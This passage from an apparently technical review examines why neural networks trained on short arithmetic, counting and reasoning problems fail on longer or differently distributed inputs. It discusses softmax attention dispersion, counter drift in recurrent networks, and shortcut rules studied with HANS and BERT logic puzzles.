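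Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned SmolLM-360M, a small language model trained on ordinary text and computer code, which could not do backwards addition beforehand. They fine-tuned versions saved at different points in its original training, and the later versions generalized to longer sums. So what counts as out-of-distribution for a model depends on more than the sums it was trained on.

### Failure in stages

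A single accuracy figure can also reflect several problems. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny one-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 00 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. Averaged over five seeds, it got 92 per cent of them right. When the same sums had an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, it got 0.08 per cent right. Only the layout had changed, much as with the Neural GPU's zero-padded multiplications. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the longer one to 44 per cent.

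The model still failed on genuine three-digit sums, although its training sums had covered all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry. In two-digit addition, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if there is a carry from the tens place and 0 otherwise. The model kept filling the hundreds place this way when the answer needed a different digit. Extra examples aimed at this error reversed the model's preference for the wrong digit, while the same number of ordinary examples did not. The share of completely correct answers still rose to only 3 to 5 per cent.

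At this point, the model often got the upper digits right and the lower ones wrong. After further training improved it somewhat, training it on the lower digits together with the correct upper ones gave 54 to 70 per cent completely correct answers, depending on the type of sum. A control group trained on other examples reached only 31 to 42 per cent. When a larger, two-layer version got the upper digits right but still made an error, the error was almost always in the tens digit. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Training aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66 to 82 per cent over ten seeds.

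These models are very small, and Shintani could see each problem clearly only after reducing the one before, so the same sequence may not appear in other networks. But the experiments show that "fails on three-digit addition" can describe at least four different patterns of error. The first occurs even on sums that the model otherwise answers correctly.

### Learning from worked steps

The networks described so far learned mainly from problems and their answers. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) also trained networks on the intermediate steps. Their agent works on a grid, where at each step it reads one square, writes a symbol there and either stays or moves to a neighbouring square. The researchers wrote a program that adds numbers in this way, recorded what it read and did, and trained the agent to predict each action.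 "Differentiable" means that small changes in the weights produce smooth changes in the output, which the usual training method requires.

The training sets contained only 20 binary sums or 225 decimal ones, none longer than three digits. The best agents made no errors on binary sums of up to 3,850 digits or decimal sums of up to 2,450, the lengths at which the computer ran out of memory. For multiplication, Papazov and colleagues trained on numbers of up to five digits and found no errors up to 600 binary or 180 decimal digits.

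To claim success at a given length, they tested five random pairs of exactly that length, five random pairs of up to that length, and every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit. For addition, the repeated-digit pairs are an easy test. In a sum such as 777…7 + 555…5, every column produces its own carry, so no carry has to travel past the next column. The truncated adder would get all such sums right, but it would fail on about two-thirds of random 2,450-digit sums. An adder that computed each carry from the previous seven columns would fail on only about one in 9,000 random sums of that length. Such a limit seems unlikely in an agent that learned from step-by-step records, but these tests would probably not have detected it.

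The researchers don't claim that testing can prove exactness. Checking whether two such agents always behave alike amounts to checking whether two Turing machines (idealized computers with unlimited memory) are equivalent. No procedure can do that for every pair, although a proof might be possible for a particular pair.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, also builds much of the procedure into the system. Before the network starts, a program multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other and puts the results on a grid. The network learns one small rule for updating each square from its neighbours, and the system applies the rule until nothing changes. The network has only 321 adjustable weights and was trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, but it got every test multiplication right at lengths of up to 4,096 bits.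 Training succeeded with all ten random seeds.

Five other designs, including two transformers, also learned the single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when the system applied the learned step repeatedly to larger grids. A network can therefore pass every test of one step and still fail at the whole calculation. Both studies show that training can produce a network that carries out a given procedure over very long inputs. They provide less evidence about whether a network would find such a procedure from answers alone, as the Neural GPU had to.

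### Predicting which tasks extend

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the forty-digit experiments, proposed a way to predict which tasks a transformer can learn from short inputs and still perform on longer ones. They started with RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do, and removed operations they expected transformers to have trouble learning. A program in the resulting language, RASP-L, has no loops or branches. It can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

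Their conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to extend to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer could do the task correctly at every length.
- A simple RASP-L program could do it too.
- The training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter RASP-L program that fits them but goes wrong elsewhere.

The last condition deals with rules like the truncated adder's. The team tested the conjecture on seven tasks.

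| Task | Simple RASP-L program found? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | trained on lengths up to 60, near-perfect at 150 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | yes | trained on up to 10 symbols, median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copy a list with no repeats | yes | trained on up to 40 symbols, perfect at 50 |
| Sort a list | yes | trained on up to 35 or more, strong at 50 |
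| Copy a list with repeats | no | fails |
| Add two numbers | no | no better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |
| Say whether the number of 1s is odd or even (parity) | no | no better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

The conjecture fits all seven, but the stronger evidence comes from changing a task so that it has a shorter program and then checking whether models extend to longer inputs. With letters beside the digits, addition has a RASP-L program, which is much shorter if the model writes the answer backwards. Both forwards and backwards models extended to longer random sums. Sums whose carries run the whole length distinguish a full adder from a truncated one. On 50-digit sums of this kind, most of the backwards models were perfect once the training numbers exceeded 40 digits, while the forwards models did not extend at all.

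Zhou, Bradley and colleagues then trained the forwards models on sums with carries of every length in equal proportion. These models also generalized to longer sums, even those with the longest carries. More varied training had the effect the third condition predicts, although long carries in the training data had helped the Neural GPU much less.

The conjecture is about behaviour, and the team does not claim that a trained transformer's weights resemble a compiled RASP-L program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large, randomly initialized transformer probably mixes many computations together. Another difficulty is that a task with no known simple program may have one that nobody has found yet. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives programs for addition, parity and copying that repeat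 a RASP-L step as often as the problem requires. In its tests, transformers that reuse their layers in the same way handled longer inputs than the alternatives did.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned part of the conjecture into a theorem. Let *f* be the correct function and let *T*ₙ be a transformer that accepts inputs of up to length *n*. An idealized learner sees the correct output for every input of up to half that length. Let *U*ₙ be the set of transformers that match all those outputs. The learner chooses one that satisfies

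$$R(T_n) \le \frac{1}{n} + \inf_{T \in U_n} R(T)$$

Here *R* measures complexity, including the number of layers, the size of the weights and how strongly distant positions influence each other. Under the rule, the learner chooses a transformer whose complexity is very close to the lowest possible. The theorem applies if a single idealized transformer, which uses positions only in certain simple ways, can compute *f* at every length. In that case, every transformer the learner chooses beyond some length is correct on its full range, including the half the learner never saw.

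Huang and colleagues show that particular tasks qualify by writing programs for them in an extended version of C-RASP, a precisely defined relative of RASP-L. They also prove that some other tasks do not qualify. They report that the theory correctly predicted successes and failures in experiments on a range of tasks. C-RASP has since become the standard tool for such proofs, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026).

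The theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) argues that theory needs to supply this length, and notes that the usual formulas for predicting a language model's error from its size and data fail to predict length generalization. The theorem also does not account for variation between training runs, like that in the forty-digit study, because its idealized learner always chooses a simple solution and ordinary training evidently does not always find one.

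### One pass, written steps or a calculator

A language model can produce a sum directly, write out the working first, or send the problem to a calculator. It may use a different algorithm in each case, so a failure in one is weak evidence about the algorithm used in the others.

A transformer makes one *forward pass* through its layers for each token it produces. The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. This limit can matter a lot for parity. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that models asked for the answer directly did not generalize to longer inputs at all, but when models wrote down a running result, most runs were perfect at length 50 once the training length exceeded 35. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports a similar improvement from combining written steps with a preference for recent positions.

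Written steps lowered accuracy on the task of finding the most frequent symbol, because the steps required a more complicated program than the task itself. Direct answers and written steps can also be hard to distinguish. A model that writes a sum backwards can use the digit it has just written to work out the next carry, so part of its working is in the answer.

When a network uses a calculator, the calculator runs the addition algorithm. The network has to recognize the problem, copy the digits into the tool and copy the result back. In 2024, McLeish and colleagues noted that even strong commercial models struggled with sums of up to 100 digits unless they could use tools. Newer models have since replaced those, so this doesn't show what current systems can do without tools. A model with a tool can still give a wrong answer if it miscopies a digit. Small transformers have difficulty copying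 long strings with repeated symbols, and any number with more than ten digits repeats at least one of them.

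## What gives way inside a transformer as inputs grow longer?

A network that adds short sums correctly and long ones badly may have learned the wrong procedure, like the truncated adder. We call this a *missing procedure*. Or it may have learned a sound procedure that depends on a condition that doesn't hold for long sums, like a schoolbook adder that runs out of room for digits. We can restore this *missing condition* without teaching the network anything about addition, whereas a missing procedure has to be learned. Accuracy on long sums doesn't distinguish the two cases, so researchers have looked at what goes wrong inside the network.

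### Positions that training never reached

Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, ignores their order. Designers therefore add a signal for each position. In a simple scheme, each position has its own embedding, which the network adds to the token's embedding. Training adjusts the embedding for the twelfth position only on examples that have a token there. If every example has nine tokens, that embedding keeps its random starting values, and the later layers never learn to respond to it.

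This problem affected Shintani's one-layer model, which got 92 per cent of two-digit sums right but almost none when they had extra zeros. The sum 49+07=056 has nine characters, and 049+007=0056 has twelve, so the last three positions were new to the model. Some familiar positions also changed their role. For example, the third character is always a plus sign in the short layout but is the units digit of the first number in the long one. The training sums had covered every digit rule, so missing rules can't explain the failure.

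Shintani also tried position signals designed around the structure of addition. With two of these schemes, the model predicted 33 and 36 per cent of individual characters correctly in the longer layout when given the correct preceding text, compared with 20 per cent for the original scheme. It still got almost no complete answers right, and only training on the longer layout helped much.

Such a network lacks part of the addition procedure. To add, it has to find the digits that belong together, but it learned to do this only at particular positions, so what it learned about the ninth position doesn't carry over to the twelfth. The rest of the procedure, which combines the matched digits, might still be intact.

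### Attention that spreads out

A transformer's attention is divided among *heads*, each of which gathers information from the tokens in its own way. A head gives every token a score for how relevant it is to the current step. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If token *i* has score *s*ᵢ, its weight is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The head uses these weights to average the information from all the tokens, and outputs the result. To pick out a single item, such as the largest number in a list, it has to give that item nearly all the weight.

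Suppose the correct item's score is 8 higher than every other score. Since *e*⁸ is about 2,981, the correct item gets about 2,981 times as much weight as any other item. Among *n* items, its share of the total weight is about 2,981 / (2,981 + *n* − 1).

| Number of items | Weight on the correct item | Weight on all the others together |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 77% |

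The correct item leads by 8 in every row. But among 10,000 items, the small weights on the other 9,999 add up to more than three times the weight on the correct one, so the output is mostly an average of wrong items. To keep 98 per cent of the weight on the correct item, its lead would have to grow to about 13. Every tenfold increase in the number of items raises the required lead by about 2.3.

A network cannot keep increasing the lead forever, as Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. Let δ be the gap between the highest and lowest scores a head can produce. Let θ be the *temperature*, a number that divides every score before the softmax and is 1 in the formula above. Then no item's weight can exceed

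$$\frac{1}{n}\, e^{\delta/\theta}$$

This bound shrinks towards zero as *n* grows if δ has a fixed limit, as it does in a transformer with a finite vocabulary. Each token enters the network as one of finitely many lists of numbers, and the layers apply continuous functions and take weighted averages, which keep the results within fixed limits however long the input is. The theorem covers heads that attend to the whole input at a temperature above zero. It need not hold for heads restricted to a fixed number of nearby tokens.

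How soon the weight spreads out depends on the gap δ. Veličković and colleagues gave a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two versions of Gemma, a Google language model, and found average gaps of 5.7 and 5.8 across the heads. A head with a gap of 5.7 can put at most about 7 per cent of its weight on one token among 4,000. The largest gap in the smaller model was 14.78, which would allow more than 99 per cent. Heads that only average over many tokens don't need large gaps.

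The team also trained a small network with one attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set, using sets of at most 16 items. Averaged over ten seeds, accuracy was 98.6 per cent at 16 items, 89.7 per cent at 128, 53.8 per cent at 1,024 and 12.4 per cent at 16,384.

In the worked example, the head still ranks the correct item first, so the procedure is present, but there are too many competing items for it to work. The trained head is a less clear case, because a wrong item sometimes got the highest score on large sets. If the values lie in a fixed range, a larger set tends to have a runner-up closer to the maximum, so a ranking precise enough for 16 items may be too coarse for 16,000.

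### A counter that drifts

Small errors can also build up from one step to the next. The clearest evidence comes from *recurrent networks*, an older design that transformers have largely replaced in language processing. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. In *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) studied a network that had to predict the next symbol in strings such as aaabbb, in which a run of a's precedes an equal number of b's. The network could predict the end of a string only if its state reflected the number of a's.

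Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, explain how a network with two recurrent units predicts the end of a string of *a*'s followed by *b*'s. Each *a* moves the state closer to one point, multiplying its distance from that point by about 0.775. Each *b* moves the state away from another point, multiplying the distance by about 1.36. When the state crosses a boundary, the network predicts the end of the string. They compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

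For the unwinding to take as many steps as the winding, the two factors must multiply to 1, but here they multiply to 1.054. After five a's and five b's, the distance is about 30 per cent too large, which is less than the effect of one extra b. After twenty of each, it is nearly three times too large, and the network should predict the end too early. The factors are accurate only near the two points, so the calculation predicts the direction of the drift more reliably than the exact length at which the network fails.

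*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), a technical report from the same line of research, gives the factors for four networks, without the minus signs that mark alternation from side to side.

| Factor for each a | Factor for each b | Product | Most a's handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 | 7 |
| 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 | 8 |
| 0.7095 | 1.455 | 1.03 | 16 |
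| 0.637 | 1.536 | 0.98 | 25 |

The two networks with products close to 1 handled much longer strings. The one that reached 16 was trained on strings with at most 11 a's. The comparison covers only four networks, and the 0.832 is only a rough substitute, because that network had no point from which its state moved away.

*Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) gives an exact result for a network simpler than a transformer, a recurrent network whose state is a single number. At each step the network multiplies this number by a weight *U*, then adds *a* for an opening bracket or *b* for a closing one. The paper proves that the network recognizes every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and no others, only if *b* = −*a* and *U* = 1.

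Suppose such a network treats any final value within 0.5 of zero as balanced. If an opening bracket adds 1 and a closing bracket subtracts only 0.99, the error grows by 0.01 with each pair, and the network goes wrong after 50 pairs. An equally small error in *U* has a larger effect. If the steps are equal in size but *U* is 0.99, then *n* opening brackets followed by *n* closing brackets leave an error of roughly 0.01*n*², and the network fails at eight pairs.

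El-Naggar and colleagues found that networks trained on longer strings came closer to meeting the two conditions, but generally still did not meet them. In one experiment, networks trained on strings of eight brackets had to decide whether a string had more opening brackets, more closing brackets or equal numbers of each. All ten runs were perfect at the training length. Average accuracy fell to 94.4 per cent at 20 brackets and 85.7 per cent at 50, although the best run was still perfect at 50. The same researchers had earlier reported in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) that more elaborate recurrent networks also failed to count correctly on sequences much longer than those in training.

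A network can count exactly. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) presents counting networks found by a method that favours short descriptions, and proves that they work on strings of any length. The drift therefore comes from the weights that ordinary training reaches. A network whose count drifts has a procedure for counting but is too imprecise to carry it out for long.

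### Calculating the decline

When attention spreads out or a counter drifts, the network appears to implement the algorithm only approximately, because its steps match the algorithm's less closely as inputs get longer. If we know how much higher an attention head scores the correct item than the others on short lists, or how far a counter's steps are from cancelling, we can calculate how much worse the match will be on longer inputs. We can't do this for positions the network never saw in training, because its response to them depends on parameters that training never adjusted.

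According to Wiles and colleagues, a network with limited precision becomes gradually more likely to make mistakes as its input gets longer, whereas a digital computer works perfectly until an input exceeds its memory and then fails outright.

But a gradual, predictable decline isn't enough to show that a network has the right procedure. The truncated adder's accuracy also falls gradually with length, and we could predict that decline from its wrong rule. We can tell the cases apart by which long inputs fail. The truncated adder gets a thousand-digit sum right if no carry travels far. An attention head that must find one item among thousands, when that item's score exceeds the others by a fixed margin, has the same difficulty whatever digits the sum contains.

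### Was it ever the general algorithm?

Someone could object that a head that finds the largest of 64 items, but not of 10,000, never had a general procedure for finding the largest item. Its weights determine its lead of 8 as well as its ranking. On this view, the weights define a procedure for short lists, and it is wrong to call the length a "missing condition" because the network doesn't have the general algorithm this implies.

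A finding about an earlier counting network gives this objection some support. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) expected to find a unit whose activity rose or fell steadily with the number of a's, but found units that oscillated. They say that nobody could read the exact current count from the network's state, although once the b's began, the number of b's still to come could be predicted from the state. They concluded that the mechanism has some, but not all, of the properties of a counter.

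Wiles and colleagues point to a network that handled strings of up to 49 a's followed by an equal number of b's. We could describe it as a machine with 100 states, which could not handle longer strings, or as a few directions of movement with matching rates of approach and departure. They prefer the second description because it is much simpler and explains how such networks handle strings longer than any they have seen. They admit that simplicity depends on the framework, so someone who starts from finite machines need not be persuaded.

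### Repairs that leave the weights unchanged

A repair can provide more direct evidence. If we restore the missing condition without changing any learned weight and the network then succeeds on long inputs, the weights must already have contained the rest of the procedure, unless the repair supplied it.

In the worked example, halving the temperature doubles the correct item's lead from 8 to 16, which raises its weight among 10,000 items from 23 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Halving the temperature adds no information about which item is correct, so if the head had ranked a wrong item first, attention would have concentrated on that item instead.

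Veličković and colleagues lowered the temperature in their trained head, using a formula based on how widely attention had spread. Accuracy rose from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent at 1,024 items and from 12.4 to 14.0 per cent at 16,384. The gains were statistically significant, but at 1,024 items the change recovered less than a tenth of the accuracy lost between 16 and 1,024 items. This is weak evidence that the head had a general procedure. A better formula might recover more, but lowering the temperature cannot correct a head that gives a wrong item the highest score.

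On thirty algorithmic tasks, the same formula did not work well when the team applied it to Gemma 2B after training. Numbers in those tasks often span several tokens, so a head that focuses on a single token can miss part of a number. When the team also used the formula during fine-tuning, the model improved on nearly all the tasks. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so we can't tell whether the model already had the procedures or learned them during fine-tuning.

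Rounding is the nearest equivalent for drift. Wei's multiplication system rounds every square of its grid to a whole number after each step, so an error of 0.01 disappears before the next step and cannot build up over thousands of steps. Wei used the same rounding with the transformers that had learned the single step perfectly, and they still failed on larger grids. Rounding only removes errors smaller than one half. Wei attributes their failure to softmax, whose weights depend on the size of the grid.

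Wiles and Elman trained a counting network on strings of up to 11 a's, and it could handle at least 18. After they made small adjustments to its recurrent weights by hand, it handled 85. This suggests that the network mainly lacked precision, though the evidence is weaker than from a repair that leaves the weights alone, since the researchers could steer the adjustments towards the right answer.

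Unusual attention can accompany a failure without causing it. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) examines transformers that infer a numerical relation from examples in their input. When the data differed from the training data, attention became too concentrated, whereas it becomes too spread out with longer lists. Spreading attention more evenly in the trained model did not restore performance, and a model trained from scratch with more even attention still did much worse on the unfamiliar data.

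A similar test is possible for untrained positions. An experimenter could give each digit in 049+007=0056 the position signal that the same digit has in 49+07=056, without changing the weights. If Shintani's model then added correctly, its digit rules would have been intact and only the part that finds the digits would have failed. Shintani's repairs all added training examples, so they don't show which part failed.

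## When does a failure show that a different rule was learned?

A repair can show that a network had already learned the right procedure, but showing that it learned a different rule requires another kind of evidence.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a *shortcut* as a rule that gives the right answers on inputs like the training examples but differs from the intended rule elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A network could succeed by judging shape, counting white pixels or checking location, and testing it on more pictures of the same kind could not show which it did. When location no longer predicted shape, accuracy fell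 to chance, so they concluded that the network had relied on location. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

A failure supports a rival rule when the rule predicts which inputs the network will get wrong and what it will answer instead. Accuracy at the level of guessing is fairly weak evidence, because a network that couldn't classify the new pictures at all would score the same. But if every star sits where the moons used to be, a network using the location rule should call every star a moon and score 0 per cent.

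### Sentences that share words

HANS, the test on which a hundred copies of BERT scored so differently, comes close to this standard. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built it to test three rules that a model might use to decide whether one sentence implies another:

- Accept any second sentence whose words all appear in the first.
- Accept any unbroken stretch of the first sentence. On this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced".
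- Accept any complete grammatical unit of the first sentence. On this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept".

They had reason to expect such rules before they tested anything. MNLI, the training dataset, contained 2,158 cases that fit the shared-word rule and only 261 that went against it. In 133 of those, the first sentence contained a negation and the second did not, so a model could keep the rule and add an exception for negation.

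The team generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. BERT scored 84 per cent on ordinary MNLI examples.

| Rule | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | 99% | 4% |
| Complete unit | 98% | 16% |

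Guessing would give about 50 per cent in both columns. BERT instead answered "implies" almost everywhere, as a model following the rules would. Three models with other designs scored 11 per cent or less wherever the rules gave the wrong answer. People also found the sentences hard, but paid online participants were about equally accurate in both cases, getting 75 per cent right when the answer was "implies" and 77 per cent when it was not.

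The rules do not fit BERT perfectly. A model that followed the shared-word rule would score 0 on every kind of sentence pair for which the rule gives the wrong answer. BERT scored 0 when the second sentence swapped subject and object, but it scored 39 per cent on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor". BERT therefore followed something close to the shared-word rule, with some exceptions.

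McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples of the same kinds to the training data, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100 per cent. The architecture could handle these sentences, so the original failure was due in large part to the training data. Retraining could also create a new shortcut. BERT had originally been perfect on passives where the second sentence follows from the first, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors". In one experiment, the added examples included passives where the second sentence does not follow, but none where it does. BERT then misclassified every passive where the second sentence does follow, probably because it had learned to reject all passives.

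### The same problems in different proportions

HANS contains sentences that are rare in the training data, but in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found failures on problems that the training method could have produced. They gave BERT logic puzzles in a fixed format, each with some facts about Alice, some rules and a query. If the facts include that Alice is smart and the rules include "if smart, evil", then "Alice is evil" is true. Each puzzle needed at most six such steps.

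The team first set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one step of reasoning. This version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps, so BERT can represent the correct procedure.

They then trained BERT on puzzles generated in one of two ways. The *rule-first* method picks facts and rules at random and works out the answer. The *answer-first* method decides which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that agree with that choice. Either method can produce any puzzle in the space, but how often a given puzzle appears depends on the method. The table gives accuracy by the number of steps required.

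| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training on both kinds together didn't solve the problem. The resulting model got 95.6 per cent of new six-step puzzles right, but only 55.2 per cent when the team slightly altered the answer-first method so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

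Accuracy in the last row of the table is lowest at two steps and then rises, which doesn't fit the explanation that BERT reasons correctly but makes more slips as the number of steps grows. The second row could fit that explanation.

Zhang and colleagues identified one cue that BERT used instead. Adding a rule to a puzzle can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer is more often "true" when there are more rules. The answer was "true" for half of the rule-first puzzles with 38 rules and for 93 per cent of those with 80. The team made a balanced set of rule-first puzzles in which the number of rules did not predict the answer, at least up to 80 rules. On six-step puzzles, the rule-first model's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 88.3 per cent with the balanced set.

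Zhang and colleagues say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the drop. But the balanced puzzles also seem slightly harder, since a model trained on them scored 97.0 per cent on the ordinary six-step puzzles and 94.4 per cent on the balanced ones. That 2.6-point difference is much smaller than the 7.2-point drop. The model trained on balanced puzzles also did better on six-step answer-first puzzles, scoring 68.1 per cent instead of 57.3.

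This is good evidence that BERT used a particular cue, but it doesn't show what rule BERT followed. When a puzzle has 38 rules, the rule count doesn't help predict the answer, so BERT must have combined the count with something else. Zhang and colleagues name other possible cues, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules. They argue that there are countless more, some too complicated to write down. Without a complete alternative rule, we can't predict BERT's answer to a given puzzle. Its wrong answers still show that it didn't implement the correct procedure exactly.

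### Shortcuts that make no mistakes

A network can also give only correct answers while following a different procedure from the expected one. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* examines tasks in which a machine has a fixed number of possible states and updates its state with each symbol it reads. In the parity task, the state is "odd" or "even", and each 1 switches it. The obvious procedure updates the state once per symbol, so 100 symbols take 100 updates, more than a transformer with a few layers can make in sequence in a single pass.

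The paper defines a shortcut as a solution that needs far fewer layers than there are symbols. The definition doesn't depend on whether the solution makes errors. One such shortcut treats every symbol as an instruction, with 1 meaning "switch the state" and 0 meaning "leave it alone". The first round combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, so that two switches become "leave it alone". The next round combines the results in pairs, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 128 symbols. The paper proves that a transformer can handle any machine with finitely many states in this way, with perfect accuracy up to whatever length it is built for. Its answers within that length therefore can't show that it isn't updating the state one symbol at a time.

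Shallow transformers did learn tasks of this kind. On each of 19 machines, the best of 20 training runs scored above 99 per cent on new sequences of 100 symbols.

For parity, an even shallower shortcut is to count the ones and then decide whether the total is odd or even. This works as long as the network classifies every total correctly. In training, each symbol was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so only about one sequence in 60,000 had more than 70 ones. A network that learned odd and even separately for each total would have been trained on almost no totals that high. It should therefore make errors on sequences with unusual numbers of ones, even at a familiar length, while a network that updates its state one symbol at a time should handle them correctly.

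The transformers' accuracy did fall as the share of 1s moved away from one half, and it was low on totals that were rare in training. A recurrent network stayed perfectly accurate. The researchers offer counting as one possible explanation and do not claim to have worked out what the trained networks compute. If the explanation is right, the networks' overall method was correct and the failure came from the incomplete second step. The networks would then have a shortcut both in this paper's sense and in the sense used by Geirhos and colleagues.

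### Stored fragments of multiplication

In arithmetic, the alternative to the schoolbook procedure is sometimes much less definite. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) represent a calculation as a graph that links each intermediate result to the numbers it came from. They propose that transformers match parts of this graph to parts that appeared in training, without learning a general way to combine them.

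GPT-4, then a leading model, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3, an older model, was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when the training data also included the written working.

A model that has learned a sound method but occasionally slips will also become less accurate as problems get larger, so a decline with size doesn't favour stored fragments over this explanation. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete about 90 per cent of ten-step calculations but only 37 per cent of hundred-step ones. Dziri and colleagues suggest, as a second hypothesis, that errors build up in this way. Slips explain less well why a model would be nearly perfect up to the largest training size and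 fail just beyond it. But that pattern would also fit a sound method that depends on positions the network never saw in training.

The team also predicted, more specifically, which digits would be right in wrong answers. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. For example, a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 8 always ends in 6. The first digit depends largely on the first digits of the two numbers. A model could learn these connections without doing the rest of the calculation, and tests confirmed that the models had learned them.

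However, a careless person using the schoolbook method would make similar errors. In 347 × 268, the middle column adds up three products and each outermost column contains only one, so slips are more likely in the middle. The pattern of correct digits therefore does little to show which explanation is right. Dziri and colleagues also report that success depended partly on whether the training examples had contained the same partial calculations. This bears more directly on their hypothesis, although a learner of the general method might also do better on steps it had practised. The hypothesis also doesn't predict which wrong product a model will give.

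### Looking one digit ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes a much more precise rule for addition. Language models usually write the leftmost digit of a sum first, but that digit can depend on a carry that starts in the rightmost column. Under this rule, a model works out the carry into a column by looking only at the next column to the right. When it adds two numbers, this is enough unless the digits in that next column add up to 9. The carry then depends on columns the model doesn't look at, so it guesses. The rule resembles the truncated adder but looks at fewer columns, and it guesses where the truncated adder always assumes no carry.

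The team tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on three-digit sums, with 100 sums of each kind. The table gives the accuracy of the first digit.

| Kind of sum | Example | Rule predicts | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens produce a carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9 and a carry arrives | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
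| Tens add up to 9 and no carry arrives | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

Almost all the errors fall where the rule predicts them. The sums in the last row involve no carries, so a model that only had trouble with carrying should get them right.

The rule predicts the number of errors less well. A model that ignored the units column could not distinguish the last two kinds of sum, so its accuracies on them would add up to about 100 per cent, however it guessed. Mistral's add up to 148 per cent and Gemma's to 167. Unless the two sets of sums differed in some other way, the units column must influence the first digit at least some of the time.

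Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule would get 97.4 per cent of first digits right overall, close to what the models scored. But they treat all 19 possible totals of a column as equally likely. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, rather than one time in 19, so the rule would get about 95 per cent right. The models scored between 94.6 and 98.0 per cent, depending on the model and on whether it first saw a worked example.

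The team also applied the rule to new kinds of sum. Adding more numbers can produce larger carries, so the next column leaves the carry uncertain more often. With random digits, the carry is uncertain about 30% of the time for four numbers and 90% for eleven. Accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts, although it was somewhat lower than predicted for eight or more numbers.

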